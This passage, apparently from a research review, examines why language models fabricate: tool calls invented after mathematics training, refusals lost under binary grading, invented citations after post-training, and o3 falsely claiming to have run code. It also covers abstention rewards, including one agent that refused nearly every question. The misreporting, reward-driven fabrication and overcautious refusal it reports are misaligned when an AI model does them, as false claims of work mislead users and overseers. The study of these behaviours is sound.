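The reflection reward made the model better at recognising its wrong drafts but barely reduced its wrong answers. The abstention reward cut wrong answers by 6 points with almost no loss of correct ones. REIN's headline result is a 58–72% reduction in a "hallucination proxy" compared with the untrained models. This proxy, shown in the last column, measures how often the model endorses a wrong draft, not how often it gives a wrong answer.

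Distinguishing between the two kinds of error helped the model abstain on the right questions. Of the GSM8K problems it abstained on, it failed about 83% in all 64 further attempts. These were arithmetic problems, though, so "missing knowledge" here mostly means a calculation the model could not perform. The experiment is a limited test of the trace-habit explanation because neither reward makes the statements in the trace more truthful.

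### Why would mathematics training make a model invent tools?

The trace-habit explanation predicts fabrication even in output no grader has checked. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools. They then gave it tasks that require a tool, such as looking up the current time in a given place.

Their test covers 296 tools in two conditions. The model has either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions, it should say that it cannot complete the request. A fabrication is a call to a tool that does not exist, often with a made-up result, or an attempt to use the irrelevant tool. As the model got better at mathematics, it fabricated more in both conditions.

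Yin and colleagues think that reinforcing confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible inventions. This is close to the trace-habit explanation, but guessing incentives can explain the result too. The training used binary grading, and every GSM8K problem has an answer, so the model never gained anything by saying that it couldn't do what the user asked. A general tendency to attempt every task could carry over to requests that need a missing tool. The trace-habit explanation also needs to account for where the habit came from, since a correct solution to a school mathematics problem seldom contains an invented fact. Training another copy with some unsolvable problems, and rewarding it for declining them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

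A second experiment gives better evidence that the reasoning trace matters. Yin and colleagues trained two copies of a model to use tools, with the same data and reward. One had to write out its thinking before acting, and the other called tools directly.

| | Fabricated with no tools | Fabricated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
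| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both copies were trained with the same reward, so the grading rule alone cannot explain the difference. But the copy that wrote out its thinking also improved more at the task. Its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other copy, so it may simply have learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns reward. Comparing the copies when their scores were equal would be a fairer test.

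Thinking can also increase fabrication in the same network. Qwen3 models let users turn the reasoning trace on or off. With an irrelevant tool available, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 36.2% of the time without a trace and 56.8% with one, and the 32-billion-parameter model 46.6% and 50.7%. Training was the same in both modes, so writing a trace can itself lead a model to misuse a tool. With no tools available, the smaller model's results in the two modes differed by only about four cases out of 296.

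The researchers then tried to reverse the increase in fabrication in the copy trained with thinking. Telling it not to use tools it did not have reduced fabrication only from 90.2% to 87.5% when no tools were available. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, worked better. The better response called the tool if it was available and said so if it was missing. Fabrication fell to 55.8% with no tools and to 71.4% with an irrelevant one, which reversed about three fifths of the increase since the start of training. The score on the training task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, so the model lost some of its ability to use the tools it did have.

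## Does the effect extend to unanswerable questions, search agents and claimed actions?

Most of the questions in the experiments so far had an answer, even if the model didn't know it. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that training with a binary reward makes models less likely to refuse such questions, and that adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training data reverses this.

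### What does binary training do to refusals?

Shi and colleagues trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a test set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in the other three models too. All the training problems were answerable, so refusing had never earned a point.

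The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, where only a refusal earned a point. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a number needed to solve the problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the changes correct.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
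|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, refused | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| SelfAware, refused | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| GSM8K, correct | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| AMC 2023, correct | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy mostly fell by a few percentage points. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4% of UMWP problems with this mixture, and needed one with about 30% unanswerable problems to learn to refuse reliably.

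SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, so refusal spread well beyond mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the answerable test sets covered only mathematics and related sciences, and a model that refused every factual question, including those it could answer, would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

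### Does reasoning training weaken abstention more generally?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects of their reasoning training.

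That comparison is weak evidence about binary grading, because both reasoning models were trained on written reasoning traces rather than with reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a series of open models published at each stage of post-training, gives more direct evidence. Its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. But for questions with missing details, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the models could be rewarded for guessing.

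Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in newer models when they compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models did much better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions did better at abstaining. Part of this difference may reflect the reasoning models' better answers.

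The researchers then retrained four small reasoning models with GRPO on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions was enough to increase abstention, and it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 percentage points. A second reward also penalized reasoning that continued after the model had identified missing information. It shortened the traces by 44% and lowered accuracy by 3 points, whereas a simple length penalty lowered it by 9 points.

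### What if the model notices the problem and answers anyway?

Reasoning models often write in their reasoning traces that something is missing, then give a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this in their tests, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

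In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained two reasoning models, mainly on mathematics problems, with a reward for abstaining on unanswerable questions. Another version had to state whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and earned extra reward if its final response matched that verdict. The tests included history and medical diagnosis.

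| | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:** before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| Abstention reward | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| Verdict first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking:** before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Abstention reward | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Verdict first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

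Before training, both models abstained in fewer than half of the cases where they had noticed the problem. The abstention reward closed much of this gap between noticing and abstaining, and the verdict closed nearly all of it. Without any training, an instruction to check for missing information increased abstention about as much as the abstention reward did. The models evidently already had much of the ability but did not use it by default.

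These cases fit the guessing explanation better than the trace-habit explanation, because the trace contains a true statement that isn't reflected in the answer. The fit is imperfect because the false answer often has a source in the trace too. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe models that replace missing information with an estimate, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and use it in their calculations.

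### Can a reward teach the model to say what is missing?

When someone forgets to include a number needed to answer their question, "I don't know" is of limited use to them. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewards a model for abstaining and for explaining why. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what is missing earns another 0.7. A second language model compares the explanation with a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1.

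Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on problems from the dataset of Shi and colleagues. About 30% of these problems were unanswerable. The table shows results on Liang and colleagues' own test set, including results for versions trained without one part of the method.

| | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained |
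|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No reward for explaining | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| No worked examples | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

The model learned to explain mostly from the worked examples. Without them, it abstained nearly as often but rarely identified what was missing, even though it was rewarded for explanations. The explanation reward added only about 5 points.

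Liang and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the untrained model, but a model trained the same way without unanswerable questions scored 10 points higher on the answerable ones.

The improvement was smaller on two test sets that the model had not trained on. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. Before training, the model already refused most of SelfAware's questions but less than a tenth of those in the researchers' own set, so how often it refused depended heavily on the kind of question.

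### Recognising unanswerable questions or declining to guess?

A model can learn to spot questions that have no answer without guessing any less often on those that do. The rewards in these experiments mostly train models to spot unanswerable questions. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and q its chance of being right if there is an answer. Under the reward used by Shi and colleagues, refusing earns u points on average and answering earns (1 − u)q. The table gives the points under three of the rewards, excluding those for format. The last column shows how large u must be for abstaining to earn more than answering when q is 10%.

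| | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Abstaining pays if u exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Gu and colleagues, abstention reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 52% |
| Liang and colleagues, correct explanation | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 52% |
| Same, wrong explanation | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | 79% |

Everyone has a birthday, so u is close to zero and all these rewards favour guessing a date. The rewards used by Gu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues even score "I don't know" below a wrong date. A model that learned any of these rewards perfectly would detect every missing premise but still invent birthdays.

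In practice, some caution does spread to answerable questions. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, adding unanswerable questions reduced wrong answers on the answerable ones from 32.0% to 22.4%, even though the model lost a point for abstaining on those. About half of the answers it gave up had been right, so it was only moderately good at choosing when to abstain. The penalty limited how often it abstained on answerable questions, and without it the rate was 36.2%.

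This limits what the restored refusals can show about the causes of fabrication. The fall in refusals from 30% to 8% under binary training supports the guessing explanation, because the model refused less often once refusing stopped being worthwhile. The recovery to 85% is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned to recognise a new kind of problem for which the right response is "I don't know".

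### Do the rewards work for search agents?

A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Whether it can answer a question depends partly on what it finds. *To Answer or to Abstain* trains such agents with a method called AWA-RL. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Abstaining earns

1 − p^γ − correction,

where p is the share of attempts at that question that an earlier version of the agent got right, with a minimum of 5%. The exponent γ, which the researchers call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1.

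Before the correction, abstaining on a question with p = 10% earns 0.90 points if γ is 1 and 0.37 if γ is 0.2. Answering earns p on average, at least at the start of training, so answering and abstaining earn the same when p + p^γ = 1. Answering therefore earns more when p is above 50% at γ = 1, or above about 24% at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0, abstaining earns nothing and the reward is ordinary binary grading.

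The correction is meant to prevent "lazy refusal", in which the agent abstains because that is easier than a long search. The algorithm compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the expected share, which is the average of 1 − p^γ. If the expected share is 40% and the agent abstains on 70%, the reward for abstaining on the question above falls from 0.37 points to −0.32, less than the reward for a wrong answer. If the agent abstains on only 20%, the reward rises to 0.68. The algorithm smooths these adjustments over several steps.

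When the researchers gave a fixed 0.05 points for abstaining, an agent trained without worked examples abstained on 99.9% of the questions. To maximize its reward, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, and the same agent trained without the credit got 49% right. GRPO's rescaling may have contributed, because it makes the size of the credit irrelevant in groups without a right answer.

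The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model before reinforcement learning. The table compares training that gave no credit for abstaining with AWA-RL at γ = 0.2. The remaining responses were wrong answers.

| Test set | | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No credit | 39.2% | 60.5% | 0.3% |
| | AWA-RL | 39.5% | 46.8% | 13.7% |
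| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No credit | 59.1% | 37.9% | 3.0% |
| | AWA-RL | 50.8% | 15.1% | 34.1% |
| HotpotQA | No credit | 67.4% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| | AWA-RL | 68.4% | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| Average | No credit | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| | AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

On average, wrong answers fell by more than a third, and only about 13% of the answers the agent stopped giving had been right. A fixed credit of 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers (27.3%) but fewer correct ones (48.8%). The questions in these test sets have known answers, so the agent had learned to abstain when it had not found one. That is much closer to declining to guess than refusing a problem with a missing number is.

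The caution was uneven, however. The agent abstained most on 2WikiMultiHopQA and still got nearly half of MuSiQue, the hardest set, wrong.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, as Shi and colleagues had done, worked poorly here. With 30% unanswerable questions and no credit for abstaining on the others, the fine-tuned agent abstained on 1.8% of the test questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* attributes the low rate to overconfidence. But the test questions all had answers, so the agent may have correctly learned to treat them differently from unanswerable ones. It may also have abstained too rarely during training for GRPO to reinforce abstaining. An agent trained without the worked examples abstained on 52% with the same mixture, and its correct answers fell from 47% to 31%.

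One published search trace shows that an agent can make a mistake in its reasoning and still answer honestly. The agent had to find how many miles of highways a Chinese city has. It misread a figure for highway density as a total of 338 kilometres, converted this to 210 miles and considered giving that as its answer. It then noted that no document stated the total, and replied that it did not have enough information.

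### What about claimed actions?

A brief search found no controlled study that trained a model with credit for abstaining or a reward for calibration and then counted its invented tool calls, invented citations or false claims of completed work.

AWA-RL comes close to testing whether the effect extends to citations. Its agents cite the documents that support their answers, and a language model grades whether the citations cover the necessary facts and whether any are irrelevant. Training gives coverage more weight than the answer. But the published results include only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Even if they showed better citations, the direct reward for citing well could explain the improvement.

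The closest work on tool calls that *To Answer or to Abstain* cites is by Xu and colleagues (2024), who gave tool-using models additional "indecisive" actions and trained them on synthetic data. Yin and colleagues used preference training against invented tool calls. Both studies trained the behaviour directly, and neither tested whether caution learned on questions spreads to reports of actions. The benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, including partway through a task, but an agent could stop at the right moment and still misreport what it had already done.

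The gap matters because the trace-habit explanation looks most plausible here. When o3 told Transluce's testers that it had run code on a laptop, it was not picking the most likely of several possible answers. A model that has run no code cannot be right when it says it has, so a calibrated model should never make the claim.

A reward can still make the claim profitable if the grader doesn't check it. Suppose a report of completed work earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and loses λ if the grader finds it false, while admitting failure earns 0. If the grader catches a share d of false reports, a false report earns

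(1 − d) − λd

on average, which is positive whenever d is below 1/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, the grader must catch half of the false reports to make them unprofitable, and with a penalty of 9 points, a tenth. If it never checks, no penalty is large enough. Changing the scores for right, wrong and abstaining therefore does nothing directly about claims that the grader takes on trust.

Caution learned on other tasks might still carry over, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, refusal learned on mathematics carried over to factual questions. RLCR's confidence, however, was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

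The missing experiment would be fairly easy to grade, because a program could compare each action a model reports with the tool log. Researchers could train copies of one model on ordinary questions, some with a binary reward and some with a ternary one, and then give them tasks in which a tool is broken or absent. If the ternary copies made fewer false reports, without any training on such reports, that would suggest they had learned to admit failure in general, as the guessing explanation predicts. If they made just as many, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have kept a habit of making unsupported claims or might have learned to say "I don't know" only to quiz questions. Training another set of copies with rewards for true statements in the trace would help to separate those two possibilities.

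## What do released models show when no reward is changed?

Checking that a cited work exists takes much longer than seeing that an answer cites something, so training may leave citations largely unchecked. Naboulsi counted invented citations in the answers of released models and found that they were rare before post-training and common after it. Asking a post-trained model for sources more than doubled the share of answers that contained an invented citation. Learning to guess could explain this behavior, but so could learning to follow instructions.

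### When does citation fabrication appear?

Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third ask for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited works, and a third for works that do not exist.

The study used twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from three series of open models, two for different sizes of Tülu 3 and one for OLMo 2. Each series has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference training, and a final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. An answer counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was invented, and an answer without citations counted as honest.

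For the obscure works, fabrication rose from 4.8% of answers in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The table shows how often each series cited anything at each stage, and the odds of fabrication relative to the base models.

| | Tülu 3 8B: answers with a citation | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 19% | 5% | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 67% | 55% | 10 |
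| After preference training | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17 |
| Final release | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17 |

Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Tülu 3's last stage, reinforcement learning, added nothing measurable. So neither binary grading in reinforcement learning nor a habit formed in unchecked reasoning traces during that stage can be the main reason these models invent citations. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reference answers was enough to make Llama answer every question.

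The base models had a low rate of invented citations because they seldom cited anything, so the rate doesn't show that they avoid inventing citations when they do cite.

The percentages are uncertain. A language model with web search judged the citations that databases could not confirm. In a check of 150 citations, it found 78% of the invented ones, and it mistook real citations for invented ones more often than the reverse. Naboulsi alone labelled the check sample, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. Errors of this size could change the 56.7% considerably but are unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

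### Why did the main prediction fail?

Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most for the obscure works. If a model has memorized the citation for a famous paper, it can give that citation instead of inventing one. For an obscure paper, it probably can't recall the real citation, and a grader who doesn't check would rate a plausible invention just as highly. Questions about nonexistent works can't be answered from memory either, but the honest reply to them is that no such work exists. If models fabricated only because they couldn't retrieve the citation, they should fabricate equally often for obscure and nonexistent works.

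The study did not find the larger increase in fabrication expected for obscure works. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4 for well-known works, and that multiplier was only 1.09 times as large for obscure works (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With twelve checkpoints, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so this result alone was inconclusive.

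Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%. The ratio fell to 0.93, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.01. If anything, post-training increased fabrication slightly less for obscure works than for famous ones.

This is evidence against the idea that post-training teaches models to invent citations specifically where they are ignorant and a grader is easy to fool. It is weaker evidence against the guessing explanation in general, because a broad willingness to supply citations would raise fabrication for all kinds of question, which is what Naboulsi found.

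### What happens when the user asks for sources?

The study's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One prompt contained just the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The table gives the share of answers with an invented citation.

| | Question only | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Twelve checkpoints:** base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
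| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| **Fifteen checkpoints:** base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 points |
| Post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 points |

With twelve checkpoints, the effect of asking for citations on fabrication was 47.8 points larger in post-trained models than in base models. Part of that gap came from the base models, which mostly stopped citing when asked to cite. With fifteen checkpoints, the gap fell to 41.5 points, though the increase in post-trained models hardly changed. Naboulsi could not explain why one of the added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, with its fabrication rising from 48% to 72%.

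Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 45% of those answers, 28 percentage points less often than when asked for citations. The difference was 13 points in the preregistered analysis, which counted a citation as real whenever the databases reported that it was. Naboulsi found that these reports were often wrong and had those citations judged again.

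The number of citations also matters, because an answer counts as containing fabrication if even one citation is invented. If a model invents 40% of its citations, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing an invented one, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. When Naboulsi held the number of citations constant in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from post-trained models citing more when asked.

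That leaves an ordinary explanation, which is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model asked for two citations, with no way to look them up, can comply only by remembering them or making them up. It could do this without having learned that fabrication earns reward. The prompt for long answers rules out length as the cause, but doesn't rule out that the model is simply following the user's request.

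Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With that prompt, 32% of answers cited anything, compared with 68% when the models were given the question alone. So the models could abstain from citing, but here too they may just have been following the instruction.

Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that doesn't check sources would favour the models that fabricate more. A simple preference model, trained on Tülu 3 answers, used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible. Given pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it preferred the final release to the base model 86% of the time. Among pairs with the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A grader that counted citations without checking them would therefore reward the model that fabricates more.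 It is unknown whether the developers' own reward models did this.

In a further experiment, a classifier that used the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 separated invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89, on questions it had not trained on. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The first result suggests that the model contained information that could have helped it withhold invented citations, but it doesn't show that the model knew they were invented.

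Naboulsi asks whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while failing at its purpose) and concludes "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not vary the reward during training.

### Can a prompt do the work of a reward?

Under Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, each question includes the score for a mistake. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on released models in *I-CALM*. They told the models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Answering would therefore earn more on average than abstaining only when a model's chance of being right exceeded 70%. They also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

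After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, so they could count how many of the withheld answers were right. Most of the training studies could only estimate this by comparing separately trained models. The table gives results on PopQA, calculated from the published rates.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right among withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini:** plain question | 45% | 52% | 3% | – |
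| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:** plain question | 56% | 44% | 0% | – |
| I-CALM | 48% | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct:** plain question | 31% | 66% | 4% | – |
| I-CALM | 22% | 23% | 55% | 10% |

Wrong answers fell by about half or more in all three models without further training. Accuracy including forced guesses stayed about the same, and GPT-5 mini still got about 45% of the questions right. It could therefore withhold many of its fabrications when the prompt gave it a reason to.

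The models abstained even when the prompt didn't announce payoffs. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. The same instruction made Llama abstain on nearly everything. It worked almost as well as the full prompt on Gemini, which answered the same share of questions with either prompt and got 32.5% of those wrong, compared with 32.2% with the full prompt.

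The payoffs did have an effect as part of the full prompt. Without them, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. Removing the five principles had a similar but smaller effect on coverage. But the model was not working out which choice would earn the most points, as tests with extreme payoffs show:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
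|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | none | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 made almost no difference. When abstaining earned 40 points, it was always the better choice, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. The high payoff seems to have acted as a cue to be careful.

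Eleven released models never abstained on medical questions, even when Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties of up to 100 points. Abstaining earned nothing in that test, which helps explain why the results differ from those of I-CALM. In the tests by Zong and colleagues, rewarding abstention changed behaviour far more than penalising errors did. The type of question and the request for a confidence score may also have contributed to the difference. Models that Wu and colleagues trained with stated thresholds ignored them too, so neither released models nor models trained this way reliably answer or abstain according to the scores in the open rubric.

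I-CALM supports one part of the guessing explanation, that models give answers they have some means of recognising as doubtful. It doesn't show why they give these answers. A model might answer by default because binary grading rewarded guesses, because its fine-tuning data contained few abstentions, or because a plain question sounds like a request for an answer.

### Do newer models guess less?

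In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison from September 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 percentage points fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only 2 points fewer correct ones. If the two models knew the same facts, which Kalai and colleagues did not show, about 4% of the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini withheld would have been right. That is close to the 5% for Chen and colleagues' model on PopQA.

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches a ternary reward with λ = 1. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0.

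Two Google models provide an unusually close comparison. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% of answers right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% right and a net score of 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to 22%, while right answers barely changed. This would be expected if Google had made the model less willing to guess without changing what it knew. But accuracy could also have stayed about the same if the newer model knew more and stopped making lucky guesses.

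By 1 November 2026, scores were much higher, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. From these figures one can work out roughly how often two of the models answered:

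| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty is larger.

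A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of a model's quality. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's published list, at 1%. OpenAI similarly argued in its 2025 post that a small model with no ability in Māori can easily respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with limited ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

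These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released later in November. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, but that developers who tried it found it unstable and more prone to hallucination. These first impressions are much weaker evidence than a count of wrong answers.

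### Has the leaderboard incentive changed?

Kalai and colleagues argued that developers build models that guess because the main leaderboards reward guessing. The Intelligence Index is now a partial exception. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total score and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

That 5% can be enough to make guessing lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and abstains on 20%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, so if the second component is 100% minus this rate, the model gets 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination. If it instead guesses on the questions it skipped and gets a quarter of them right, its accuracy rises to 65% but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, and its total falls from 8.5 points to 6.5. If accuracy had counted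 for the full 15%, the same guesses would have raised its score by 0.75 points.

This change can't explain the better scores of 2026, since many of the models came out before October. Developers may have responded to AA-Omniscience, to customer complaints or to the research on abstention. They may also have improved their models' knowledge, which reduces wrong answers without making the models less willing to guess. If two models never abstain, one that knows 80% of the answers will give less than half as many wrong answers as one that knows 50%.

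A company could make a new release look much more cautious by changing its hidden standing instructions, without changing the rewards used in training. I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by 32 points with a few lines of text, a larger drop than the one between the two Gemini models. Models on a leaderboard also differ in how long they reason, and some entries for Claude include a fallback model that can take over a request.

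Laboratories could remove much of this uncertainty by disclosing how they reward abstention. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Readers can't tell from this aim alone whether OpenAI pursued it through a ternary reward, a confidence score, fine-tuning examples or instructions.

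System cards measure the outcome instead. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hallucination section covers performance in cases that users had flagged, and the deception section includes a test with a broken search tool. Such tests are closer than trivia questions to the false claims about actions that Transluce found in o3. But flagged cases are a selected sample. If users flagged them because an earlier model had made a mistake, a new model might do better partly by chance, since even the old model would not repeat every mistake if it tried again.
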